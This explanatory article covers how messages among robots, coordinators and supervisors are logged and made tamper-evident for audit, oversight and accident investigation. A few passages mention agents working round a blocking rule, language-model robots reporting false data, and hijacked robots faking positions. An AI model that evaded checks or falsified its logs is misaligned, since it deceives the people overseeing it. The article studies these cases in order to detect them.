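# Logging messages between robots for audit, human oversight and accident investigation

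## What do the robots in a team tell each other, and who oversees them?

A robot team consists of two or more robots whose actions depend on messages from one another or from a shared coordinator, a program that assigns tasks, routes or rights of way. Examples include vehicles that carry shelves through a warehouse, drones in a light show and driverless trucks in a mine. A supervisor is the person responsible for watching the team and can stop or redirect it. The message log records the messages among the robots, the coordinator and the supervisor. Companies keep these logs mostly to find faults in their systems, but the logs can also help outsiders check how the work went, supervisors step in while it is under way, and investigators explain an accident.

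### The messages

Some of the rules for warehouse robot traffic are public. Two German industry associations, VDA for carmakers and VDMA for machine builders, have developed a voluntary message format called VDA 5050 so that robots from different makers can work under one coordinator. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) sets out version 3.0 of the format and calls the coordinator "fleet control".

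An order in this format lists points on the floor and the stretches between them, and marks each as released or not yet released. The robot may drive the released part of the route, but must stop at the last released point unless an update extends that part in time. The order for a single trip may therefore arrive in several instalments, and anyone checking later whether the robot had permission to be at a certain spot needs every instalment up to the time it was there.

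Under VDA 5050, a robot confirms that it has received an order by sending a new status message that includes the order's number, rather than a separate acknowledgement. If this status message doesn't arrive, the coordinator may send the order again. Orders travel over wireless links without guaranteed delivery, so a log entry for a sent order does not show that the robot received it.

Telemetry is the regular stream of status data. A VDA 5050 robot publishes its state (position, load, battery, progress along the route and current errors) whenever something relevant changes, and at least every 30 seconds. An optional second channel carries position and planned path more often, for display on a screen.

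Robots that share floor space also need permission to enter certain zones. Before entering one, a robot adds a request to its status message. The coordinator grants, queues or rejects the request, and can attach an expiry time to the permission. The robot keeps the request in its status while it is inside the zone and removes it after leaving, which releases the zone. The coordinator can also revoke a permission, but has to treat it as valid until the robot confirms the withdrawal. Otherwise it might send a second robot into a zone that the first has not left.

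Robots that explore or survey an area share their measurements. In *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026), robots controlled by language models send their neighbours map entries that record which robot measured what, where and in which round. They also announce their next move and give a short reason for it.

Warnings and calls for help differ in what the robot can still do. A robot with a dirty laser scanner sends a warning, but it carries on and takes new orders. A robot that tries to pick up an object that is not there must stop driving, though the coordinator can give it other work. A robot that has lost track of its position reports a "FATAL" error, which means it can neither continue nor accept a new order until a person intervenes.

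VDA 5050 has two kinds of stop message. A pause halts automatic driving but leaves the order in place, while a cancellation ends the order. A robot that follows fixed lines may drive on to the next point before it acts on a cancellation. VDA calls cancellation unreliable over the network and warns against treating the format as a safety standard. The log entry for a stop command shows only that the command was sent, so investigators need telemetry to tell whether the robot then stopped.

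### Three arrangements

Most commercial robot teams have a central coordinator. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes an early large case, the Kiva system, in which robots carry shelves to workers who pick goods from them. A program called the Job Manager allocates robots, shelves and stations, and exchanges well over 100 types of message with the programs that represent each robot and station. When a worker needs a product from one side of a shelf, the Job Manager instructs the worker's station to request that shelf from a certain robot. The station does not have the shelf's location, so the robot's program looks it up. Once the shelf arrives, the station requests the side that holds the product, but the request does not include a reason. After the pick, the station releases the shelf, and the robot's program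 requests a place to store it.

The designers gave each program only the information its job required. This keeps the traffic small, but it means no single message explains why a robot crossed the hall. To find out why, a reader of the log has to follow the chain of messages down from the customer's order.

A central arrangement makes record-keeping much easier. In VDA 5050, every channel connects a robot to the coordinator or a display, never to another robot, so a logger at the centre can capture all the traffic that follows the format. This also holds for mixed fleets. Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* describes an April 2024 test in Dortmund in which eight robots from different manufacturers moved goods around a 500-square-metre field under one master control.

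In a drone show, a ground control station takes the coordinator's place. In mines with driverless trucks, vehicles with human drivers join the traffic. In the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, a reporter rides into an area where these trucks operate. Before the car could enter, a controller confirmed over the radio that it was visible in the system. The system then surrounded the car with a virtual bubble, which makes the trucks slow down or stop. A screen in the cab showed "permission lines", the routes that the trucks were about to take, and each vehicle had an emergency button that could stop the system. The controller's confirmation was spoken, so a log of data messages will not contain it unless someone also records the radio.

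Robots can also negotiate as equals, as they do in a swarm. Each robot exchanges messages with its neighbours, and the group decides who goes where without a central program. Because each robot keeps its own record of the messages it sent and received, an investigator has to collect the separate logs and fit them together. The content is also harder to capture, because the robots reach an agreement through offers and replies. *Liquid Interfaces* (2026), a proposal for negotiation among autonomous systems in general, would record the statement of an intention, the bargaining and the execution as separate events. A later reader could then recover the terms and policies that led to an outcome, which an ordinary log of requests and responses leaves out.

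In the newest arrangement, a language model turns a plain-language instruction into a series of robot actions and passes them to machines or other programs. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, sketch a factory in which such a planner routes a vehicle, the vehicle hands a crate to a robot arm, and a checking program issues a halt. Messages flow mainly downwards, often through intermediaries. Du and Chen point out that an instruction the model has made up can pass through three delegations before any machine moves. If the last robot carries out its order correctly, a log that begins with that order will show nothing wrong. Plain-language instructions are also harder to check than a VDA 5050 order, which software can compare with a fixed template, because a sentence such as "clear the aisle" can be interpreted in more than one way.

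A company could also combine these arrangements, for instance by putting a language-model planner on top of an ordinary fleet coordinator. It would then need the records of both.

### The people involved

The supervisor wants to know which robot is stopped now, why, and whether it needs a person. Supervisors also create records when they report equipment failures and departures from approved operating limits. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), the state regulator's code of practice for driverless mining equipment, includes both kinds of report among their tasks.

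The operating company wants to find the fault, prevent a repetition and get back to work. Under the Western Australian code, it should record, report and investigate incidents in consultation with the system's builder and the regulator. After an injury, it may also want to show that it used the machines as the builder specified. The manufacturer needs the record to diagnose its product and to defend it if someone blames it. Where different firms supply the robots, the coordinator and the language model, each has a reason to look for the cause in another firm's part. Du and Chen add the insurer, who has to put a price on the loss.

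An accident investigator wants the full sequence of events, including the parts that embarrass the people involved. A regulator wants to know whether the company followed the rules, which is easier to judge if different sites keep comparable records. The records that sites must keep by law vary with the country and the type of machine. The injured person or their family wants an explanation and perhaps compensation, but usually has the hardest time getting the evidence. The log is usually stored on the operating company's servers, in a format the manufacturer chose, so those who hold it may have something to lose from its contents.

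### Four kinds of record

Engineers choose the entries in a debugging log to help them find faults, so the log may lack what an accident investigator needs. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot left alone in a room with a vase, which is found in pieces an hour later. The robot's log shows that its bumper touched something. An expert may know that the robot meets a wall about every 30 seconds when crossing the room and every 5 seconds when turning, so a contact after 15 seconds suggests that it hit the vase. But the robot may instead have bumped into a cat, which then knocked the vase over in fright. A record of the robot's position every five seconds might have settled the matter, but the developers hadn't thought to log it because they didn't need it.

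Telemetry gives a truck's position but not the instruction behind its movement. A position trace shows that a truck turned left at a junction, but the reason may be an order from the coordinator, another truck's claim to the road ahead or a command from a person.

A flight-recorder-style device stores data on board so that investigators can read it after an accident. The ethical black box, a proposed robot counterpart of the aircraft recorder, would store a robot's decisions as well as its sensor data and actions. Such devices are far from routine in robotics. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) reports that developers generally build logging for one problem at a time, with little thought of reuse, and offers a general black-box design as a remedy. Even a good recorder covers only the robot that carries it, so an investigator trying to explain a collision between two vehicles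 needs both recorders and the messages between them.

An audit trail is a log, which may draw on all the other records, kept so that someone outside the operation can check who did what, when and on whose instruction. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) describes a program, RobAuditor, that interprets a robot's execution traces as an account of its activities, runs checks on the task and produces a concise audit trail. This summary is easier to read than the raw data, but an outsider who doubts it will want to see the raw data too. Kacianka and colleagues require any record used to assign responsibility to be accurate, complete and impossible to change afterwards. Debugging logs often fail to meet these requirements. Du and Chen observe that such logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries arose or whether any have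 disappeared, so they are open to dispute once liability is at stake.

### Auditability, oversight and accountability

Auditability, oversight and accountability are separate aims, and a team can achieve one without the others, though people often treat them as one. Auditability means that others can check afterwards what happened. Oversight means that someone can intervene in time. Accountability means that someone answers for the result. A message log directly supports auditability, but it supports oversight and accountability only if further conditions are met.

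A log can hold many events and still leave an auditor's question unanswerable because a field is missing. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, but its reasoning also applies to robots. It describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a rule, changes the text and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was finally sent, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the rule. Similarly, if a site requires a person's approval before a robot enters a certain zone, but the log does not record approvals, years of position data will not show whether staff followed the requirement.

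To oversee the robots, a person has to receive their messages in time to prevent harm, understand them, and have both the authority to act and a control that works. A log that the robots upload at the end of a shift may be useful for an audit, but it arrives too late for this. Wurman and colleagues describe a Kiva site where an electrician had to drive a large lifting platform onto the robots' floor. The staff used the system's software to close off the area, and the robots took other routes while the warehouse kept filling orders. This worked without needing the log, because the staff knew about the danger beforehand and had a tool that changed the robots' behaviour. The Department of Mines and Petroleum likewise wants emergency procedures that isolate all or part of the area and shut the machines down, whatever the system records.

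Accountability involves questions beyond engineering. In their vase example, Kacianka and colleagues separate the cause of the damage from the questions of who is responsible and who is liable. Even if the robot broke the vase, the owner may be responsible for using the robot near fragile objects against the instructions. If the maker had sold the robot for such rooms, the maker may be responsible for not giving it a way to detect vases. Lawyers and, if necessary, a court would settle liability. A log can supply evidence about the cause, but investigators will sometimes have to report that the cause is unknown.

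Nian and colleagues say that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and it is hard to see how anyone could assign blame fairly without evidence. But an auditable system is not necessarily accountable. A company may have a complete, unaltered log of a collision while its contracts with the robot maker and the software supplier do not specify which of them had to prevent it. For anyone to be held accountable for an injury, someone must have had a duty to prevent it, and a court, regulator or insurer must be able to obtain the log and act on it.

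## How are the messages recorded, and what must each entry contain?

Many robots run ROS 2, an open-source collection of software for building robots. A ROS 2 robot's software is split into programs called nodes, which exchange data by publish/subscribe messaging. A node publishes a message on a named topic, and every node that subscribes to that topic receives a copy. If a warehouse vehicle finds a pallet in its way, one of its nodes might publish a warning on a topic called "blocked_aisles" that the coordinator and the other vehicles subscribe to.

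The warning carries no addressee, because the publisher can send it without identifying the subscribing nodes. An investigator who wants to know which vehicles should have received it must find out which were subscribed at that moment. ROS 2 can notify a program whenever a publisher and a subscriber connect or disconnect, so a site that logs these notices can reconstruct the list of recipients.

### How a message crosses the network

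ROS 2 passes the message to DDS (Data Distribution Service), a messaging standard for finding subscribers and delivering data to them. Fernandez (2015) explains this choice in a ROS 2 design article. The first version of ROS used TCP, an internet protocol that resends lost data but works badly over unreliable wireless links. DDS runs over UDP, which sends data without checking that it arrives, and developers can choose how much reliability to add.

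Under the "reliable" setting, DDS may resend a message until it arrives. Under "best effort", it tries to deliver the message but may lose it. ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings*, the official guide to these options, lists best effort as the standard choice for sensor data, where a fresh reading usually matters more than a complete series. Ordinary topics use reliable delivery by default, with a queue of ten messages.

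Messages can be lost even under reliable delivery. With the default queue, a subscriber that falls more than ten messages behind can miss the oldest ones. A developer can also give messages a lifespan, after which ROS 2 silently drops them. Suppose a stop warning has a lifespan of half a second and a weak signal delays it by a second. The warning never reaches the vehicle's program, but the sender's log still shows it as sent.

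ROS 2 sets up each connection between a publisher and a subscriber separately. It connects the two only if the publisher offers at least the quality of service that the subscriber requests, so a subscriber that requests reliable delivery receives nothing from a best-effort publisher. These rules also apply to recording, because the usual ROS 2 recorder is a subscriber.

### What the recorder writes

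The standard recorder, rosbag2, subscribes to the topics its user selects and writes the messages to a recording called a bag. Older versions of ROS 2 stored bags by default in SQLite, a general-purpose database. The default is now MCAP, a dedicated format developed by the company Foxglove. According to Foxglove's *MCAP as the ROS 2 Default Bag Format*, rosbag2 typically ran SQLite in a fast mode that could corrupt the data if the recording was interrupted, although users could switch to a safer mode.

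For each message, an MCAP file stores the channel (which identifies the topic), a sequence number, the times of recording and publication, and the data. It also stores a description of the data's structure, so a reader can decode the message years later without the original software. The format has no field for the sender, the addressee or the message that prompted this one. If a route planner and a person with a joystick can both publish speed commands on the same topic, the file records the commands but not which of the two sent them, unless the developers put that information in the data.

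The publication time and sequence number in an MCAP message record can mislead a reader. If the publication time is unavailable, the recorder must fill that field with the recording time, so two identical times may mean that the send time is unknown. The sequence number can come from the publisher or the recorder, or it can be zero. If the recorder numbers messages as they arrive, the series has no gaps even when messages were lost on the way, so only numbers assigned by the publisher reveal the loss.

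MCAP can also store checksums, which reveal accidental damage to a file. Someone who deliberately changes the file can recalculate them, so detecting tampering calls for signatures or chained records.

*The accountability gap in ROS2*, a 2026 discussion on the Open Robotics forum, includes some practical experience. Several participants were promoting their own tools, so their reports are not independent tests. One developer ran a recording add-on alongside a simulated robot and rosbag2. All 1,694 messages that the add-on had fingerprinted were also in the rosbag2 recording, with identical content. In another run, the developer killed the recorder early and got an empty file. MCAP can group messages into chunks before writing them, and the recorder had stopped before writing the first chunk. A robot that loses power in an accident could lose the last seconds of its record in the same way.

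### Orders and states in VDA 5050

VDA 5050, the message format for mixed warehouse fleets, also uses publish/subscribe messaging, but sends every message through a central program called a broker. It runs on MQTT, a protocol common in industrial equipment. To send an order to the robot with serial number 0001 from the maker KIT, the coordinator publishes it to the topic "vda5050/v3/KIT/0001/order". These messages are easier to audit than a general ROS 2 broadcast because the topic identifies the recipient.

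Every message starts with a header that contains a number, a time in milliseconds, the protocol version, and the robot's maker and serial number. VDA specifies that the number goes up by one with each message sent on a topic, whether or not the message arrives. If a logger holds state messages 500 and 502 from a robot, it missed 501. The coordinator may still have received 501, since its copy travelled separately.

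The header identifies the robot, but not the coordinator, in messages sent in either direction. A site with a main and a backup coordinator therefore needs to add a field showing which one issued an order. The header also lacks a time of receipt. For orders, the time of the state message in which the robot confirms the order gives an estimate of when it was received.

VDA 5050 links other messages by number as well. Each action in an order has an identifier, which the robot uses when reporting whether the action is waiting, running, finished or failed. An error report can refer to the order or action that caused it. When a robot requests entry to a zone, the coordinator's answer includes the request number. That number only has to be unique among the robot's active requests, so the robot may reuse it later. Anyone searching the logs for a request therefore also needs the robot's serial number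 and the time.

When a robot connects, it leaves a "last will" message with the broker, which publishes it if the connection breaks. Because the robot prepared this message in advance, the time and number in its header are always out of date, and an investigator who sorts the log by header time will put the disconnection too early. The time at which the logger received the message is a better guide. After losing the connection, the robot keeps its order and drives on to the last released point, so it may have been moving during a gap in the central log.

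State messages can also combine events. VDA encourages robots to send one update when two changes are related, and each robot model has a minimum interval between updates. The log may then show that a robot passed a point and began to brake, without showing which happened first.

A site may run several robot fleets in one building, some with their own coordinators. Open-RMF, an open-source framework built on ROS 2, connects such fleets through fleet adapters, programs that translate between each fleet's own interface and a common set of messages. A recorder on the Open-RMF side captures the translated messages. If an adapter mistranslates an instruction, investigators can find the error only by comparing that record with the fleet's own log.

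### Where to put the recorder

A recorder at the sender shows what messages a robot or coordinator sent, in the order it sent them and with times from its own clock, but it can't show that they arrived. With best-effort delivery, the sender doesn't even have a receipt to store, because this mode works without acknowledgements, as micro-ROS's *Quality of service* explains for the version of ROS 2 that runs on small controllers.

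A recorder at the receiver shows what reached the robot, which is usually the more important fact when someone asks why it failed to stop. But a message that never arrived leaves no entry there, and investigators can detect the loss only from a gap in the sender's message numbers. The record may also be hard to recover if the robot has burned or sunk. Nor does a record of arrival prove that the robot accepted the message. A VDA 5050 robot rejects an order update that is older than the one it already has, so the log must also include the robot's error reports.

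A central recorder is the easiest to run because it keeps all entries in one place and uses one clock for their recording times. But it receives its own copy of each message over its own connection, so its log can differ from what the robots received. For example, if the coordinator sends an order to a vehicle that is out of wireless coverage, the broker's copy reaches the recorder by cable while the vehicle's copy, sent by radio, is lost. The log then contains an order the vehicle never received. An overloaded recorder's queue can also overflow and lose a warning that the vehicle received and acted on, so the vehicle appears to have braked for no reason. Messages that robots send directly to each other may not reach a central recorder at all.

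The site can also capture data packets on the network. This requires no changes to the robots' software, and it includes traffic that nobody thought to select. But it misses messages between two programs on the same computer and radio traffic outside the range of the capture point. If the robots encrypt their messages, the capture shows only that two machines exchanged data, and when.

Some developers on the Open Robotics forum put the recorder in the path of the command. One of them described a program that receives each speed command from the planner, records it and only then forwards it towards the motors. The record is therefore written before the robot moves, whereas a recorder that only subscribes to the messages may record a command late or never. The developer acknowledged that one unrecorded command could still get through before the gap became apparent, and had tried the program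 only on a simulated conveyor. Another participant pointed out that any program that sends commands straight to the motors bypasses such a recorder. The recorder is also an additional part whose failure can stop the robot.

In a dispute over whether a robot received a message, the best evidence comes from logging messages at both the sender and the receiver and matching the entries by message number. If both recorders were running, a message that appears only in the sender's log counts as lost. The site can also use the matched logs to measure its own message loss by robot or by area of the hall.

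Recording messages can disturb the robots. *ROS2 QoS Reliability Issue* describes a monitoring program that couldn't keep up and slowed down the publisher, even though its subscription used best effort and should have had no such effect. This is one developer's experience with one set-up, but it is a good reason to test a robot team with the recorder both on and off. Foxglove's *Announcing the MCAP storage plugin for ROS2* reports that MCAP recorded more data per second than SQLite for all message sizes tested. Foxglove has an interest in the result, and the benchmark measures write speed rather than the share of messages that a working robot team loses.

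### The fields of an entry

The table lists the fields a message log needs for an outsider to follow what happened. The right-hand column shows an invented entry in which a coordinator allows a robot to enter a zone.

| Field | Question it answers | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who gave the permission? | Coordinator, main server |
| Addressee | Which robot was it for? | Robot 0007 |
| Sequence number | Is a message missing before or after this one? | 1207 |
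| Send time | When did it leave the coordinator? | 14:32:07.118, coordinator's clock |
| Receipt time | When did it reach the robot, if at all? | 14:32:07.164, robot's clock |
| Payload | What did it permit? | Request 311 granted until 14:32:37.000 |
| Software version | Which programs wrote and read it? | Coordinator 5.2.1, robot 2.8.0 |
| Map version | Where was the zone at that time? | Hall 2, version 14 |
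| Message it responds to | What prompted it? | State message 90552 from robot 0007 |

Suppose robot 0007 entered the zone at 14:32:40 and hit another vehicle. The payload shows that its permission had expired three seconds earlier. In VDA 5050 the coordinator can extend a permission by resending the answer with a later expiry time, so an investigator would next look for message 1208. If the log skips from 1207 to 1209, an extension may have been sent but lost before it reached the recorder. If the series is complete and contains no extension, the robot entered without a valid permission. If the receipt time for 1207 had been empty, the investigator would need to find out why the robot set off at all.

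The entry records the two times separately and identifies the clock that produced each, because the 46-millisecond difference between them includes any disagreement between the clocks. The software and map versions matter because companies change both. If someone redrew the zone the day after the accident, an investigator using the current map would look at the wrong area of floor. In VDA 5050, an order identifies the map but not its version, and the version in the header is that of the protocol, so the logger has to get the software and map versions from elsewhere. It can store them once per session and again after every change.

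A site may also want to record who was in control. VDA 5050 robots report an operating mode, which shows, for instance, whether the robot is driving automatically or a person is driving it from its own controls, but doesn't include the person's name. The developer of the add-on described on the Open Robotics forum therefore gives each operator a code. In the simulated test, the record showed that operator "op-7f3a" had manual control for about 20 seconds.

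Forum participants disagreed about whether a log should also contain the reason for an action. The developer who started the discussion complained that bags record what a robot did but rarely why. Another participant replied that tools for tracing behaviour back to written requirements are already widely used, but agreed that robotics needs better ways to work out why something happened. A third had built a safety program that runs between the planner and the motors and records each intervention. In its sample record, the planner commands a forward speed of 0.8, the safety program passes on a speed of zero, and the entry lists wheel slip as the main cause. Someone who recorded only the planner's topic would conclude that the robot had ignored a command to drive.

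Research on logging for software agents run by language models has reached similar conclusions about missing fields. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods by where, what and how they record. "Where" covers a whole run of a task, a single call to a model or tool, and communication between agents. "What" includes inputs and results, running times and costs, the situation the agent acted in, its stated reasoning, and its permissions. "How" distinguishes between building recording code into the agent's software and intercepting data at the software's boundaries, such as its connection to an outside tool.

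Most of the methods compared in the survey capture each agent's activity well but record messages between agents less consistently. According to the survey, the log must preserve who took part and how they were related, as well as what happened at each end. Reasoning and permissions are also often missing. Logging code built into an agent gives richer context, while interception captures activity outside the agent's own software but makes it harder to tell which agent caused it. Few methods use both.

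These findings concern software, and robots also involve positions, radio gaps and moving machinery. The point about messages still applies to robot teams, where a good record of each vehicle may show little about how one vehicle's message led another to act. Wang and colleagues also warn that putting logs into the same format doesn't make their contents mean the same thing. In a mixed fleet, makers may differ on whether "paused" includes an emergency stop, so it is safer to keep the original messages alongside any translated version.

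### How much to keep

Messages take up little space. For example, 50 robots that each send one 2-kilobyte message a second would produce 100 kilobytes a second, or 8.64 gigabytes a day. MCAP adds about 31 bytes of labels to each message, which increases the total by roughly 1.5 percent.

Camera images are much larger than the messages. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up 921,600 bytes. At 30 images a second, one camera produces 27.6 megabytes a second, or about 2.4 terabytes a day. That is about 276 times as much as the messages of the whole fleet, which take up about 3.2 terabytes a year. With a camera on each of the 50 robots, the site would have to store about 120 terabytes a day.

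Compression makes recordings smaller, but they are still large. Fixstars, a software company, compressed a 7.9-gigabyte sample recording from Autoware, an open-source system for driverless vehicles, to 2.7 gigabytes. Video formats shrink camera images much further, but they lose fine detail that might matter later.

On these figures, a company has little reason to delete messages to save space, and can keep all of them for as long as the law or its own rules require. It has to be selective with bulky sensor data such as images and laser scans. A common solution is a ring buffer, a fixed amount of storage in which new data overwrites the oldest. ROS Index's *rosbag snapshot* describes one such tool for the first version of ROS and compares it to a dash cam. The tool exists because limited disk space makes constant recording impractical and interesting events in a test often come unexpectedly.

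Rosbag2 has the same function, called "snapshot mode". It holds the latest messages in memory and writes them to disk only on request, such as when another program detects an error. The user sets the buffer's size in bytes, so the period it covers depends on how fast data arrives. One gigabyte holds about 36 seconds of video from the camera in the example, or nearly three hours of messages from all 50 robots. If both share one buffer, the video pushes the messages out within about 36 seconds. It therefore makes sense to write messages to disk continuously and use the buffer only for sensor data.

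Saving on request also needs a good trigger. Software can detect an emergency stop, a lost position, a broken connection or the loss of permission inside a zone. But a vehicle may brush against a person without detecting the contact, and by the time the person reports it, the buffer has overwritten the data. A power failure wipes a buffer held in memory. The cause may also predate the buffer's contents, for example if it was a map change made that morning, which is another reason to keep the full message log.

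In a robot team, the trigger to save buffered data has to reach more than one machine. When two vehicles collide, the best view of the accident may come from the camera of a third, which has no fault to report and will soon overwrite its images. The coordinator can tell every robot nearby to save its buffer, but that message can get lost. Robots that can't receive it need buffers large enough to keep the data until they are back in contact.

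*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* describes a black box for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital, where some areas have no network coverage. The prototype is a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and stores its data on a memory card. The design calls for a power supply separate from the robot's, so that the black box doesn't interfere with the robot. The recorder can log ROS messages, signals from the robot's internal wiring and messages that the robots exchange. After each mission the robot returns to its charging station and copies the data to a central server.

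To save space, the black box filters each source of data and can ignore insignificant changes, and a settings file limits how often it stores each kind of data. This suits a wheel sensor, but a filter that dropped a repeated warning would remove evidence that the warning was sent more than once. The device also stores one timestamp per entry, taken from the message if it has one and otherwise from the device's own clock, but doesn't record which it used. The designers had tested the system only in a laboratory, with one robot at a time, and still planned long trials in the hospital to find out how much storage it would need.

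## How can anyone tell that the record has not been altered?

A company that holds the log of an accident may have a reason to alter it. Robot 0007, for example, entered a zone at 14:32:40, after its permission had expired at 14:32:37. If someone at the company changes the expiry time to 14:32:57, the robot appears to have had permission, and suspicion moves to the other vehicle. In an ordinary recording, this edit may leave no trace.

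Others may also have a motive to alter the record. White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019), in *Black Block Recorder*, warn that a robot's maker could cut or alter its records after an accident. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, point out that companies running different parts of a system may be competitors and reluctant to share information. A warehouse with robots from different firms could face the same problem. Intruders also want to hide what they did. Shah (2019), in *Security Landscape for Robotics*, gives the example of a manufacturer that attacks a rival's emergency-stop software to halt the rival's production.

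Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that others can detect a later change or deletion, but they can't stop someone who controls the log from changing it.

### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

The methods all use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32-byte fingerprints. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different messages with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

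A robot that signs its messages digitally has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The robot's software calculates the message's fingerprint and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. A reader recalculates the fingerprint and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if someone has changed the message or signed it with a different key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It doesn't show whether other messages are missing, because a company can delete a message together with its signature.

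A hash chain makes such deletions detectable. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The table shows a four-entry log before and after someone edits the second entry. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot 0007 requests the zone | 3f9a | 3f9a |
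| 2. Coordinator grants it until 14:32:37 (edited to 14:32:57) | b21c | 77e0 |
| 3. Robot 0007 reports entering at 14:32:40 | 08d4 | c95b |
| 4. Robot 0007 reports a collision | e6f1 | 1a3d |

If the editor changes only the text of entry 2, an investigator who recalculates its fingerprint gets 77e0 instead of b21c, and the check fails. A more careful editor would also replace the fingerprints of entries 2 to 4 with those in the right-hand column, which makes the chain consistent again. The edit can then be detected only if someone outside the company had already received the original last fingerprint, e6f1. Sending out this fingerprint makes later changes to any entry up to that point detectable.

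A sealed chain proves that the entries are in the order the recorder wrote them and that nobody has since changed, removed or inserted any. Entries written after the last seal are not protected. If the company sealed the log after entry 3, someone could delete a later entry, such as the collision report, and the remaining entries would still match the seal.

In a Merkle tree, the software calculates a fingerprint for each entry. It then combines the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 into one, does the same for entries 3 and 4, and combines the two results into a fingerprint called the root. Editing entry 2 changes the fingerprint of the first pair and the root, but not that of the second pair. Someone with the original tree can therefore trace the change to entry 2 without reading entries 3 and 4.

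A Merkle tree also lets the company prove that an entry belongs to the sealed log without revealing the others. For entry 2, it hands over the entry, the fingerprint of entry 1 and the combined fingerprint of entries 3 and 4. An investigator uses these to calculate the root and compares it with the sealed one. In a log of a million entries, this takes 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. A company could prove the content of one disputed message without showing a competitor the rest of the day's orders. But the company chooses which entries to show, so an investigator who needs to know everything that was recorded still has to see the whole log.

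### Machines that check each other's logs

A machine could also keep two logs and show each to a different partner. Suppose a coordinator gives two robots permission to occupy a zone at the same time, though it has space for only one, and records each permission in a separate log. Each log looks correct on its own. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a way to expose this kind of double record in computer networks.

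Under PeerReview, a machine enters each message in its own log before sending it, and attaches a signed fingerprint of the log up to that entry. The receiver checks the signature, enters the message in its own log and returns an acknowledgement with a signed fingerprint of that log. The acknowledgement lets the sender prove that the receiver logged the message, and the sender's signature lets the receiver prove who sent it. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by the same researchers, describes how such evidence can settle disputes in which two machines accuse each other of failing.

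Each machine also has witnesses, which are other machines that check its log. The machines that deal with the coordinator pass its signed fingerprints on to its witnesses. A witness then asks the coordinator for all entries between the oldest and newest of these fingerprints. If the coordinator has kept a single log, the entries form one chain that contains every fingerprint. A coordinator that has kept two logs can't produce such a chain, and the fingerprints it signed prove that it kept both.

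The witness also feeds the logged inputs into a clean copy of the machine's software and compares the results with the logged outputs. This exposes a machine that broke the rules even if its log is intact. The check works only if the software always produces the same outputs from the same inputs, so the log must also include anything that could vary, such as the timing of events. If a machine doesn't respond, the witnesses can't tell whether it is withholding information or has lost its connection, so they mark it as suspected until it does.

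Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on file servers, video streaming and a peer-to-peer email system. In the email test, three faulty machines reported that a stored item did not exist, and PeerReview exposed each one after its first false answer. PeerReview raised the average time for a minimal file-server request and reply from 78 to 1,624 microseconds, mostly because of the signatures. In the email system, having five witnesses check each machine raised that machine's traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits a second. An extra 1.5 milliseconds matters little for a message that a robot sends once a second, though signing may take longer on a robot's small processor than on these servers.

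PeerReview's guarantee requires that a machine or at least one of its witnesses be honest. If one company controls the coordinator and every robot in a warehouse, it could make them all keep the same false history. To prevent this, at least one witness would have to belong to someone else.

Robots pose a further difficulty because they act on the world as well as send messages. A robot can explain a move to the left by falsely reporting that its sensors measured a strong wind from the right, or it can log one movement and make another. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) simulated 125 robots moving to a destination as a group. Ten hijacked robots kept the rest away from the destination by posing as other robots and reporting false positions between the rest and the destination.

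Gandhi and colleagues propose adding two simple chips to each robot, at about €3 each. One certifies the sensor readings and the other certifies the motor commands, so that other robots can check the log against both. Each robot must regularly show that enough others have checked and approved its log, or the chip on the motor side can shut it down. The number of approvals required is one more than the number of robots an attacker is assumed to control, so at least one must come from a robot the attacker does not control. The scheme assumes that the attacker can reprogram a robot but has no time to alter its hardware, whereas a company that wants to falsify its own records has both the time and the tools to alter it.

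### Recorders and shared ledgers for robots

Several robotics projects store records or their fingerprints on a distributed ledger, a database that several parties keep copies of and add to under agreed rules. The best-known type is the blockchain, which groups entries into blocks and links them in a hash chain. To rewrite an old entry, someone would have to get enough of the parties to accept the change.

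The Black Block Recorder adds a ledger to rosbag2. It builds a hash chain for each topic and publishes only the fingerprints to the ledger, while the messages stay in ordinary storage. The robot and the recorder sign each batch with separate keys, so an attacker would need both keys to add a false fingerprint. The ledger accepts fingerprints only in ascending order. After a power failure, the recorder can continue from the last fingerprint.

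White and colleagues calculated the network load for a small research robot, the TurtleBot3, which records about 1,000 messages a second on 20 topics, or 1.4 megabytes a second. Publishing every fingerprint would take about 400 kilobits a second, while publishing one per topic per second would take about 110 kilobits a second, roughly 1 percent of the recorded data. The chain would still include the messages whose fingerprints were not published, so investigators could detect a change but would locate it less precisely. In a test on a single computer, not a working robot, the recorder lost about as many messages as standard rosbag2 until the processor reached its limit.

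A robot that loses its network connection can't publish fingerprints. If it crashes while out of range, the ledger will have no fingerprints covering the accident, which is the most important part of the log.

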